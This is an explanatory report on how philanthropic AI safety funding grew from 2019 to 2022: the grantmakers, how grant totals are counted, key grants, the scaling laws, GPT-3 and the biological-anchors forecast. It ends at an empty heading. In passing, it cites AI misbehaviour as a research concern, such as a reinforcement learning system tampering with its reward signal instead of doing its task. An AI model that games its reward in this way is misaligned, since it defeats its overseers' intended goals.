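# Growth of philanthropic AI safety budgets between 2019 and 2022

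## The funders, and what a grant total measures

Philanthropic AI safety budgets are the sums that foundations and wealthy individuals give to work meant to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI, such as humans losing control of very capable systems. This work includes technical research on making AI systems do what people intend, research on how governments and companies should govern AI, and training people for both. Between 2019 and 2022, a handful of donors paid for most of it. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna gave through the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his fortune with Skype, gave mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave through the FTX Future Fund until FTX went bankrupt in November 2022.

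The funders' giving grew between 2019 and 2022, but how fast is harder to say because they publish no joint account. Many of the quoted totals come from two private individuals, Tyler Maule and Stephen McAleese, who each built a spreadsheet from public grant lists and had to decide what to count and in which year. For example, one five-year grant can correctly be counted as $12 million in 2021 or as $2.4 million a year.

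Most of this money had ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money or careers. Its donors call work aimed at the long-run future "longtermist", a category that covers AI risk, pandemic risk and the growth of the movement.

### The four funders

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Its staff choose grants, but outside partners pay most of them. An investigator, often the officer in charge of a subject area, develops a proposal with the potential grantee over one to three months, then makes a written case to senior staff. If they agree, Open Philanthropy recommends the grant to a partner, usually Good Ventures, which does its own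 legal checks and sends the money. Good Ventures has no full-time staff and relies on the recommendations it receives. Open Philanthropy was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and still says it chooses causes by how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little philanthropic money the problem attracts, and how much additional funding could achieve (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

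The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which describes itself as a "virtual fund", organises applications and evaluations, and donors then decide where their own money goes. It started in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity to which Tallinn had donated. SFF says a changing group of independent assessors makes the recommendations, using a scoring method it calls the S-Process. The donors' priorities guide the assessors but do not bind them. Tallinn has supplied most of the money, though other donors, including the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, joined some rounds.

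The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with Bankman-Fried's money and closed nine months later. It took applications from the public and also gave chosen individuals budgets to make grants on its behalf, a practice called regranting. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, puts the fund's acceptance rate for applications at about 4%. Its grants varied widely in size. Ought, a non-profit building a research assistant on top of language models, received $5 million, while one individual received $50,000 for six months of safety research.

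The Long-Term Future Fund is much smaller, and part of its income comes from the other funders. It is one of four funds in EA Funds, which collect donations from the public and institutions, and a small panel of named managers decides on applications. *July 2021*, a payout report by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, records a switch from fixed rounds to rolling applications. The managers accepted 54% of applications in the second half of 2021, not counting those they rejected at first sight. McAleese calculates a median AI safety grant of $25,000 for this fund, compared with $100,000 for SFF and $257,000 for Open Philanthropy. He also estimates that only about half of the roughly $20 million the fund had given since 2017 went to AI safety.

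### What counts as AI safety

McAleese counts research that aims to reduce risks from advanced AI, including human extinction, and excludes work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on jobs. Governance research and the training of safety researchers also belong in the count, since the same donors fund them for the same purpose.

A total of charitable grants leaves out three other sizeable sources of money. One is AI companies, which employ their own safety teams. McAleese estimated what DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture, a London start-up, spent on theirs by multiplying a guessed head count by a typical salary and then doubling the result. He chose to double it as a compromise between two non-profits, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Redwood Research, whose total expenses were 1.6 and 3.3 times their wage bills. His estimate was $32 million a year,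 with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The head counts date from the end of the period or later, so the estimate is a poor guide to spending in 2019.

Ordinary academic funding is even harder to measure. McAleese's estimates range from $220,000 to $64 million a year, depending on how much loosely related university research he counts, and he settles on a conservative $1 million.

Finally, grant totals omit equity investments. By McAleese's count, Anthropic had raised over $7 billion in venture capital and Conjecture $25 million. Investors expect a return, and Anthropic spends most of its money building and running its models. Even a tenth of that $7 billion, if counted as AI safety funding, would far exceed every grant total for the period.

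Movement-building is harder to classify because student groups, conferences and careers advice bring people into global health and animal welfare as well as AI safety. Of the FTX Future Fund's giving up to the summer of 2022, a reader of Maule's tally counted $20 million for AI and $34 million for effective altruism. Counting both as AI giving would raise the total to $54 million, but nobody knows what share of the $34 million served AI safety. It is more defensible to count programmes that train AI safety researchers and leave out spending on the movement's general growth.

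### Which year a grant belongs to

In January 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended a five-year grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. The grant renewed support that had begun in August 2016. McAleese puts it at $11 million, while Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* lists $11,955,246, after an update in April 2024.

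A total by award year counts the whole $11.96 million in 2021. A total spread over the five-year grant term counts $2.39 million in each year from 2021 to 2025. For 2019 to 2022, the first method therefore includes the full grant, while the second includes only $4.78 million because the other $7.17 million falls in later years.

A second grant makes the effect on trends visible. In March 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $13,277,348 over four years for Neil Thompson's research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on how AI and computing are developing, as Good Ventures' *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — AI Trends and Impacts Research (2022)* records. Here are the two grants under both methods, in millions of dollars:

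| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI, by award year | 11.96 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MIT, by award year | 0 | 13.28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both, by award year | 11.96 | 13.28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CHAI, spread over term | 2.39 | 2.39 | 2.39 | 2.39 | 2.39 |
| MIT, spread over term | 0 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| Both, spread over term | 2.39 | 5.71 | 5.71 | 5.71 | 5.71 |

Counted by award year, giving is roughly level in 2021 and 2022 and then drops to zero. Spread over the grant terms, it more than doubles in 2022 and stays at that level. Someone who saw only the award-year figures could conclude that funders pulled back in 2023, even though both research groups still had money to spend.

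Counting grants in the year they were awarded is better for studying why donors gave more, because that is when they decided. Spreading grants over their terms comes closer to what researchers had available in a given year, but it assumes that researchers spend evenly, which grant lists can't confirm.

### Promised, paid and published

A commitment is money promised to a grantee, and a disbursement is money actually paid. The difference hardly affects Open Philanthropy's totals, because its partners have made over 99.5% of the more than 3,500 grants it has formally recommended. It does affect dates. In 2023 the median wait for payment after conditional approval was 25 days for an American non-profit and 52 days for a university, so a grant approved in December may well be paid the following year.

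Other funders' lists are less firm. The Survival and Flourishing Fund warned in its *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* that some of the listed grants might not happen if they proved hard to arrange, and that it might add others later. Bergal and colleagues' *Long-Term Future Fund December 2021 grant recommendations* mentions three approved grants, totaling $102,000, from which the grantees later withdrew. These changes are small compared with those at the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed before paying all the grants it had promised, leaving a bankruptcy estate that could try to recover some of the money already paid out.

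A grant total for a recent year is nearly always too low because grant pages can take time to appear, and it rises as they come out. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* explains how the communications team drafts a description, the investigator checks it, and the grantee sometimes reviews it. The page may then sit in a backlog or wait for the grantee's own announcement. Open Philanthropy withholds a few grants altogether to protect grantees from hostile governments, to deny information to political opponents, or because the grantee wants privacy.

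Maule faced this problem when he estimated 2022 giving from data he gathered that summer. A reader pointed out that he could not simply multiply eight months of Open Philanthropy grants by 12/8. Maule explained that he had treated the record as complete only to about June and had divided it by 0.49, the share of earlier years' giving dated between January and June. Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants on record for 2022 then stood at $42.5 million, so his method gives about $87 million for the year, while multiplying by 12/8 gives $64 million.

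### Counting the same dollar twice

When one fund finances another, adding their grant lists together can count the same money twice, once when the first fund's donor gives it and again when the second fund grants it to a researcher. SFF's second round of 2021 included $1,417,000 from Tallinn to the Long-Term Future Fund. The fund's managers had already reported receiving $675,000 from him through SFF by July of that year, equal to more than two-thirds of the $982,469 in grants that their July report covers.

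Open Philanthropy's grants to the Long-Term Future Fund create the same double-counting problem on a larger scale, since they made up about 40% of the fund's income in 2022. McAleese removed these grants from the Open Philanthropy column. He doesn't mention doing the same for Tallinn's money, so his totals probably include a small amount of double counting.

### How $13 million went missing from the AI column

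In late summer 2022, a reader commenting on Maule's post mistakenly concluded that the FTX Future Fund had given ten times as much to AI as Open Philanthropy. The reader had broken down Open Philanthropy's $42.5 million by label and found $26.2 million under "Longtermism", $14.4 million under biosecurity and only $1.8 million under AI, all of it from a single grant for a five-year fellowship for eleven machine-learning researchers. The reader compared that $1.8 million with the $20 million FTX had by then given to AI projects through 76 grants, and suggested reasons for the difference, such as FTX's willingness to experiment and its fast decisions.

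Maule replied that the labels had misled the reader. Open Philanthropy nests some focus areas within others, and "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" is a subset of "Longtermism". A grant's page on the website shows both labels, but the downloadable file keeps only one. He pointed to a March 2022 grant of over $13 million that had both labels online but only "Longtermism" in the download. He did not name the grant, but the month and amount match the MIT grant.

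Moving that one grant back raises Open Philanthropy's AI figure from $1.8 million to about $15 million. FTX's figure is then about a third larger, rather than eleven times as large, so most of the gap the reader had been explaining did not exist. Maule offered the grant only as an example, so other AI grants may also have been listed under "Longtermism". He later made the warning more prominent in his spreadsheet.

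### The two public tallies

Maule published *Historical EA funding data* in 2022, after a *Time* journalist had looked for an aggregate figure and could not quickly find one. He combined the public grant records of effective altruist organisations and used his own judgement to sort Open Philanthropy's 25 focus areas into a few broad causes. The dataset covers $2.6 billion since 2012, about 63% of it for global health. AI is grouped with biosecurity and much else under longtermism and catastrophic risk, and readers immediately asked for a finer breakdown. Maule left out about a fifth of Open Philanthropy's giving, on subjects such as criminal justice reform, and had no data from Longview Philanthropy or Effective Giving, which advise large donors. He did not adjust for inflation.

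These choices explain why Maule's total for 2019 differs from that of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which included every entry in Open Philanthropy's database and added guesses for undocumented donors. His tally is a good guide to how effective altruist money as a whole moved between causes, but a poor guide to AI safety funding.

McAleese's tally is the closer fit. He used a script to pick out AI safety grants from the databases of Open Philanthropy, SFF, the FTX Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, then charted them by year, finding an average rise of about $13 million a year. Open Philanthropy's column fluctuates because he enters multi-year grants whole, as he notes, citing the CHAI grant. His "Other" column holds a few large cryptocurrency gifts, including about $15 million to MIRI and $25 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from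 advanced technology. It omits a 2021 cryptocurrency gift to that institute worth $665 million, far more than anything else on the chart. He considers his totals conservative because they also exclude smaller funds, most individual donors, universities and companies.

McAleese's figure for FTX needs the most care. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and he understood that many grants made after 11 August had to be returned to the estate. He therefore stopped counting at the start of August, which gave a total of about $32 million for AI safety. He warns that even this may be too high, because he worked from the fund's list of grants and could not tell how many had been paid.

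## 2015 to 2019: the first large grants

Before Open Philanthropy made its first large grants, AI safety work cost only a few million dollars a year. According to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, an early count published by the Centre for Effective Altruism in February 2017, nearly all the work in 2014 took place at MIRI and Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which together spent $1.75 million on it. Spending across the field reached $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, by which time more than 50 organisations had some kind of AI safety programme.

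The figure for 2017 is a forecast, and its author called the 2017 data "a very loose guess". The published total is $10.5 million, but spending by field adds up to about $9.1 million. Most of the difference is a guessed $1 million for the Center for Applied Rationality, which is included in the total although the breakdown by field has no entry for rationality training.

The author worked from organisations' budgets and counted money in the year the work took place. For example, the author counted none of the money from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 round of grants in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. Where an organisation worked only partly on AI safety, the author estimated the share. For company teams, the author guessed how much time researchers spent on safety and counted each full-time researcher as $300,000 a year.

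This makes the count close to a total spread over the grant term, so it isn't comparable with an award-year total for 2022. It also includes about $2.1 million of company spending. Excluding that leaves roughly $7 million for universities and non-profits in 2017, which is the better baseline for philanthropy. The forecast came out a month before Open Philanthropy announced a grant worth $10 million a year to a single organisation.

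### Karnofsky's case for AI

In two 2016 essays, Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, explained why he wanted to spend much more on AI safety. The language-model results of 2020 came later, so they can't have prompted the original decision.

The first essay, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at 10% or more. He considered that figure only moderately robust, but was highly confident that a thorough investigation would give a probability of at least 1%.

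He gave little weight to surveys or to estimates of when affordable computers would match the brain's processing power. The survey he thought most useful had asked leading researchers by what year they saw a 10% chance that machines could do most human jobs. Their median answer was 2024 and their mean was 2034, but he suspected that they had answered off the cuff.

He relied mostly on long conversations with three young AI researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. They had been listing the kinds of reasoning that people could do and machines could not, and discussing what research might close each gap. The list did not look especially long, and no item clearly required decades of trial and error. Taken together, the views of the people working on the list pointed to a 10% chance or higher.

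This is thin evidence for such an important figure, as Karnofsky acknowledged. The three were not a representative sample, the conversations were undocumented, and he did not expect to persuade outsiders. He said what would have lowered his estimate, such as a longer and more varied list of problems or lower odds from his advisers. But nobody outside the conversations could check whether he had weighed them well.

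The second essay, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, made the case for giving. In it, Karnofsky judged the cause by its importance, neglect and tractability, Open Philanthropy's three usual criteria.

He considered AI important mainly because terrorists or authoritarian governments might misuse it, or a highly capable system might pursue a badly specified goal and cause a catastrophe by accident. He did not think such an accident especially likely, since he expected people to take precautions, but he thought the stakes more than made up for the low probability. If he had estimated a negligible chance over 20 years, he would have kept AI as a focus area but given it lower priority.

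On neglect, Karnofsky saw only a few organisations working on the problem, most of them connected to effective altruism and overlapping little with mainstream machine learning. Elon Musk, the main funder of the Future of Life Institute's grants, had turned his attention to OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale. He conceded that well-funded AI companies might eventually do this work themselves.

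His biggest doubt had been tractability. He had thought future AI would differ so much from existing systems that technical work on its risks would be wasted. He changed his mind partly because that argument is weaker if transformative AI arrives within 20 years, and partly because researchers had shown him problems they could already work on, such as how to keep a reinforcement learning system from tampering with its reward signal instead of doing its task.

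He worried that he was in an "echo chamber", and that alarming press coverage could lead to premature regulation. To test his views, he asked 35 AI researchers to talk with him, looking especially for critics, and held 25 conversations. He met fewer strong sceptics than he expected, though a few well-known researchers who might have been sceptical declined to talk.

Karnofsky also said it might be a long time before Open Philanthropy recommended large sums, because it had more money than staff time and he saw few projects ready to fund. Open Philanthropy had made AI a priority by 2016 and expected to give more as it found suitable grantees, so some later growth was likely even if nothing new happened in AI.

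### OpenAI, March 2017

The first very large grant came less than a year later. OpenAI, then a non-profit research laboratory, had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed broader support. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) records $30 million in general support, at $10 million a year for three years. In return, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and shared responsibility with one other member for overseeing its safety and governance work.

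Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It reasoned that its AI work would matter most if transformative AI came early, and that OpenAI would then probably have far more influence than any group working only on risk. It was also comfortable with the size of the grant because OpenAI's other funders had pledged $1 billion, and the grant equalled about 3% of that.

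Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI mainly gained the endorsement of a safety-minded funder. Hoffman and Open Philanthropy broadly agreed that the money was secondary, but disagreed about whether the funder's association with OpenAI would make AI safer.

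Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Amodei was also one of the three researchers behind the 10% estimate. The same small group was therefore involved in both the estimate and the grant, though that doesn't make either wrong.

Whether the $30 million OpenAI grant belongs in an AI safety total is debatable. Open Philanthropy listed it under risks from advanced AI, but most of OpenAI's work at the time went into making AI more capable. Excluding it reduces the 2017 total for the grants described here, counted by award year, from $33.75 million to $3.75 million.

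### MIRI and the AI fellows

The other $3.75 million went to MIRI, whose researchers worked on the mathematical theory of safe AI. Open Philanthropy had given MIRI only $500,000 in 2016 because it doubted MIRI's approach, found the quality of the research hard to judge, and feared that a larger grant would look like a strong endorsement.

By October 2017 Open Philanthropy was willing to give the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) $3.75 million over three years. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* gives two main reasons. A highly regarded machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a way of assigning sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Open Philanthropy had also made more AI grants by then, so this one would stand out less. Most of its advisers' arguments still left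 it sceptical of MIRI's research, but it now saw a real chance that the research would prove extremely valuable. It aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget, and in 2019 it added $2,652,500 over two years.

Karnofsky had also wanted fellowships to bring more technically trained people into the field. Open Philanthropy lists $1,245,000 for the first class of its AI Fellowship in 2018 and $2,325,000 for the second in 2019.

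### A $55 million think tank

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended its largest AI grant up to that point, $55 million over five years, to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Both Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* and Georgetown's *Largest US Center on Artificial Intelligence and Policy Comes to Georgetown* give the amount. CSET's first director was Jason Matheny, who had run the American intelligence agencies' research organisation.

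Open Philanthropy wanted governments to have good technical advice before they made big decisions about AI. It thought national security officials paid too much attention to technological superiority and too little to accidents and arms races, which the pursuit of superiority could make worse. It said the grant was large partly because a new centre needs a long commitment. It also said that, even with this grant, it gave less each year to AI than to global health or scientific research.

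Open Philanthropy listed several ways the grant might fail. It might be too early for useful advice on such a speculative subject, or the centre might prompt premature regulation. The case for the grant also depended heavily on Matheny, and Open Philanthropy said it would have to reconsider its support if he left.

CSET's remit covered security and emerging technology generally, with AI as its initial focus, so not all of the $55 million went to reducing catastrophic risk. Public grant lists do not show how much of it did.

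### Where to start counting

The CSET grant also makes it hard to say how much Open Philanthropy gave in 2019. The award date is January 2019, and Muehlhauser (2019) announced the grant on 28 February in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*. But Open Philanthropy had already included it in its review of 2018, so it left the grant out of its 2019 highlights.

The table below shows three ways of totaling the OpenAI, MIRI, fellowship and CSET grants, in millions of dollars. It assumes that each fellowship class runs for five years, as the 2022 class does. The last column compares 2019 with a hypothetical 2022 total of $60 million, chosen only to show the effect of the method.

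| How the grants are counted | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | Growth from 2019 to an imaginary 60 in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By award year | 33.75 | 1.25 | 59.98 | None |
| By award year, with CSET in 2018 | 33.75 | 56.25 | 4.98 | 12-fold |
| Spread over the grant term | 11.25 | 11.50 | 24.29 | 2.5-fold |

The CSET grant makes up 92% of the $60 million total for 2019 when grants are counted by award year. Measured from that total, budgets grew little. Open Philanthropy's own review counts the grant in 2018, which makes growth from 2019 look very rapid. Starting from 2018 is no more reliable, since the award-year total rose 48-fold between 2018 and 2019.

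Spreading each grant over its term gives a steadier series, but the total drops to about $13 million in 2020, before counting any new grants, because OpenAI's last $10 million falls in 2019 and MIRI's first three-year grant ends that year. The spread total is still the least misleading of the three starting points, and any award-year total for 2019 should appear both with and without CSET.

80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) separately estimates that about 10% of effective altruist funding in 2019, or $40 million of $416 million, went to risks from AI. Ben Todd, who wrote the article, produced the figures in early 2020, adjusted them in 2021 and called them "extremely rough".

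That is less than the CSET grant alone, so he can't have counted the whole grant as AI funding in 2019. He probably used something close to a spread count. By that method, the grants in the table account for $24 million, and the other $16 million could plausibly have come from Open Philanthropy's smaller grants and from other donors, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund's first round. If he had placed CSET in 2018, he would have needed to find $35 million elsewhere, which seems too much for that year.

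*Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, an inflation-adjusted analysis of 107 grants, finds that the annual total rose by about $9.3 million a year between 2015 and 2021. The correlation is 0.65, so the trend line accounts for only about 42% of the variation between years. With seven yearly totals, a standard test gives roughly an 11% chance of a correlation at least that strong if there is no trend. The analysis finds no clear change in the size of individual grants. If the upward trend is real, it came mainly from Open Philanthropy making more grants, as one would expect from Karnofsky's 2016 plan to build up the field.

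## 2020: scaling results and compute-based forecasts

Two developments in 2020 might have led donors to spend more on AI safety than Karnofsky's 2016 plan implied. Researchers at OpenAI showed that language models improve predictably as they grow, and Open Philanthropy released a forecast of when transformative AI might arrive. But Open Philanthropy had started the forecast in 2019, before the main scaling results came out, and its estimate was not far from Karnofsky's in 2016.

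### A formula for improvement

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, and the arithmetic this takes is called compute. Researchers score the predictions with a number called the loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next.

In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported how the loss changes with scale. They trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens, mostly using the transformer, the design behind modern language models. When data and training time were plentiful, the loss followed a power law:

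loss = (8.8 × 10^13 / number of parameters)^0.076

For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the formula gives a loss of 2.30. With ten times as many parameters, it gives 1.93, which is 16% lower. These losses correspond to geometric mean probabilities of about 10% and 14% for the correct token.

Kaplan and colleagues fitted similar laws for training data and for compute. The last two columns here are arithmetic from their exponents:

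| What grows | Exponent | Loss after a tenfold increase | Growth needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 84% of the old loss | about 9,100-fold |
| Training data | 0.095 | 80% | about 1,500-fold |
| Compute | 0.050 | 89% | about a million-fold |

The important finding was how regular these returns were, though they were poor for anyone seeking a low loss for little money. The trend held over more than six orders of magnitude, so a company could train small models and predict how well a much larger one would do before paying to train it. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve must flatten eventually, since the loss can't fall below zero. Nobody could predict from the loss alone which tasks a model would be able to do.

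"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) estimated that a company with ten times the compute should make its model about 5.4 times larger and use only about 1.9 times as much data.

### GPT-3

OpenAI tested this advice within months. In May 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any comparable earlier model. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. Kaplan and colleagues count about six floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, for each parameter and token, which puts GPT-3's training at about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

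Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3, down to 125 million parameters, to see whether the power law would continue. It continued for two more orders of magnitude of compute, with only slight deviations.

They then looked at what the lower loss was good for. Until then, researchers usually adapted a language model to a new task by training it further on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues left GPT-3's parameters alone and put a few solved examples, typically 10 to 100, into the text that the model had to continue. This is called few-shot learning. Here are some of the scores, as percentages of correct answers:

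| Task | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, few-shot | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 64.3 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| StoryCloze (ending of a short story) | 83.2 | 87.7 | 91.8 |
| HellaSwag (most sensible continuation) | 78.9 | 79.3 | 85.6 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 14.6 | 29.9 | 44.5 |

GPT-3 beat the best earlier results on only two of these five tasks, though most of the competing models had been trained specifically for the task. It also scored poorly on some tests of reading comprehension and logical inference. A bug in the data filter had left some test questions in the training text, but Brown and colleagues found that this had little effect on most scores.

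GPT-3 added to the scaling laws by providing evidence that lower loss came with broader abilities and that larger models made better use of examples. It was still possible that the abilities people cared about most would need something other than size.

Kaplan and colleagues' advice on how to divide compute between model size and training data turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and found that data should grow in step with parameters, so GPT-3 was far too large for the amount of text it was trained on. The likely reason for the error, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is that Kaplan and colleagues extrapolated from the early part of training runs, which favoured big models trained briefly. The correction changed how companies divide their compute but did not undermine the finding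 that more compute gives a lower loss.

### Work that began before GPT-3

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote the forecast. In Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, she dates the work to between about May 2019 and July 2020. The order of events was:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3 |
| May 2019 | Cotra starts her forecast |
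| January 2020 | Kaplan and colleagues publish the scaling laws |
| May 2020 | Brown and colleagues publish GPT-3 |
| July 2020 | Cotra finishes most of the draft |
| September 2020 | She posts it online |
| March 2022 | Hoffmann and colleagues correct the scaling laws |
| August 2022 | Cotra publishes a revised forecast |

GPT-2 came out before the decision to make a forecast, so language models may have played some part in that decision. The scaling laws and GPT-3 came too late to influence it, but Cotra's forecast did use the results of Kaplan and colleagues to estimate how much data a very large model would need.

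Open Philanthropy called this kind of research "worldview investigations". Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* that the team first took up several questions about risks from AI. Each question took longer than expected, so the team narrowed its work to whether transformative AI had a reasonable chance of arriving within a couple of decades. Karnofsky grouped the resulting reports with other topics "relevant to our future funding priorities". The team's next job was to assess the risks and what they meant for current priorities.

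Cotra reported her results for 2036 in particular to test Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. That estimate already guided Open Philanthropy's giving, and with Cotra's forecast, outsiders could now inspect and dispute the reasoning.

### The six anchors

When Cotra posted her *Draft report on AI timelines* in 2020, she asked readers not to share it widely, partly because its conclusions did not yet represent Open Philanthropy's "institutional view". She defined transformative AI more strictly than Karnofsky had, as software that would make the world economy grow about ten times faster, at 20% to 30% a year, if people used it wherever it was profitable.

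In her 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system with the techniques of the time, and then when someone would be able and willing to pay for it. Since nobody had trained such a system, she based her compute estimates on biology, which is why the report is known as "biological anchors".

A companion report by Joseph Carlsmith, also at Open Philanthropy, supplied the starting point. Carlsmith estimated how fast a computer would need to be to match the human brain, given the right software. He compared several methods, such as counting the signals that pass between brain cells and calculating the physical limits on the energy the brain uses. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second was more likely than not to be enough, and that there was less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10^21. The range is wide because neuroscientists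 don't know how much of the brain's detailed chemistry matters for thinking.

Cotra used six anchors:

| Anchor | What it compares training with | Rough compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to about age 30 | 10^24 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized model on tasks lasting seconds to minutes | 10^29 to 10^32 | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, on tasks lasting minutes to days | 10^32 to 10^35 | 30% |
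| Neural network, long horizon | The same, on tasks lasting days to decades | 10^35 to 10^38 | 15% |
| Genome | Training a model with as many adjustable values as the human genome holds | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animal brains since nervous systems evolved | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that all six anchors were far too low. The compute figures are round numbers meant to show scale. Cotra gave each anchor a probability distribution rather than a single value, and the three neural-network ranges here come from multiplying round inputs.

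The horizon is how long a model must think, in human terms, before it gets one useful piece of feedback. A language model gets feedback after every token, so its horizon is about one second. A model learning to run scientific projects might get feedback only after days of work, so each piece of feedback would take far more compute. Cotra thought that learning new skills efficiently would probably require long horizons, so she put 45% of the weight on the medium and long ones.

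The lifetime anchor is the cheapest by far. At the price Cotra assumed for 2020, its 10^24 FLOP would have cost $10 million. GPT-3 had used about a third of that compute and was nowhere near transformative, which is a good reason to give the anchor so little weight.

### From an anchor to a date

To estimate what developers could afford, Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and that this amount would double about every 2.5 years. Cotra also assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result about every 2.5 years. The largest training run was assumed to cost $1 billion in 2025, with spending doubling every two years until it approached 1% of the output of the largest national economy, then growing only as fast as that economy.

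The medium-horizon anchor has the most weight, so it makes a good example. Suppose the model needs 10^16 FLOP for each second of thinking, ten times Carlsmith's figure, because software is less efficient than the brain. The logarithmic midpoint of the medium-horizon range is about 32,000 seconds, or nine hours. Cotra's median model needs 22 trillion data points. Multiplying the three gives about 7 × 10^33 FLOP.

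The next step is to find the year in which a developer could afford that much. Below, the last column multiplies the other three to give the affordable compute in terms of 2020 algorithms:

| Year | FLOP per dollar | Gain from algorithms since 2020 | Largest training budget | Affordable compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 × 10^17 | 4-fold | $1 billion | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 2030 | 1.6 × 10^18 | 16-fold | $5.7 billion | 1.4 × 10^29 |
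| 2040 | 2.6 × 10^19 | 256-fold | $181 billion | 1.2 × 10^33 |
| 2043 | 5.9 × 10^19 | about 590-fold | $198 billion | 6.9 × 10^33 |

On this path, transformative AI becomes affordable in about 2043. If the compute requirement were ten times larger, the date would move by only about four years, because hardware and algorithms would keep improving.

Cotra's full model repeated this kind of calculation across the full range of each input, then combined the anchors by weight. *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's review on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the result as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra summarised it as about 15% by 2036, with a median of about 2050. Both medians are later than my example's 2043 because the full distribution gives more weight to larger compute requirements.

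### A forecast that ignores biology

Open Philanthropy also commissioned an estimate that initially used no facts about brains or computers. In a report published in March 2021, Tom Davidson asked what someone should expect if they knew only that researchers had been trying to build AI with human-level general abilities since 1956 and had not yet succeeded. He called his starting assumptions "semi-informative priors".

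Davidson adapted Pierre-Simon Laplace's 18th-century rule for estimating the chance of an event that has never happened. In its simplest form, the rule gives a 20% chance of success by 2036 after 64 years of failure up to 2020. Davidson thought this was too high because the rule starts from a 50% chance of success in the first year. Lowering that chance to 1 in 300 reduces the estimate to about 4%. He then counted researchers' working years and compute, both of which were growing quickly, as well as calendar years. This raised his central estimate to about 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

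This probability is about half of Cotra's figure, and it depends heavily on the chance Davidson assigned to the first year. Still, someone who rejected every biological comparison could reach a probability too high to ignore.

### Objections to the anchors

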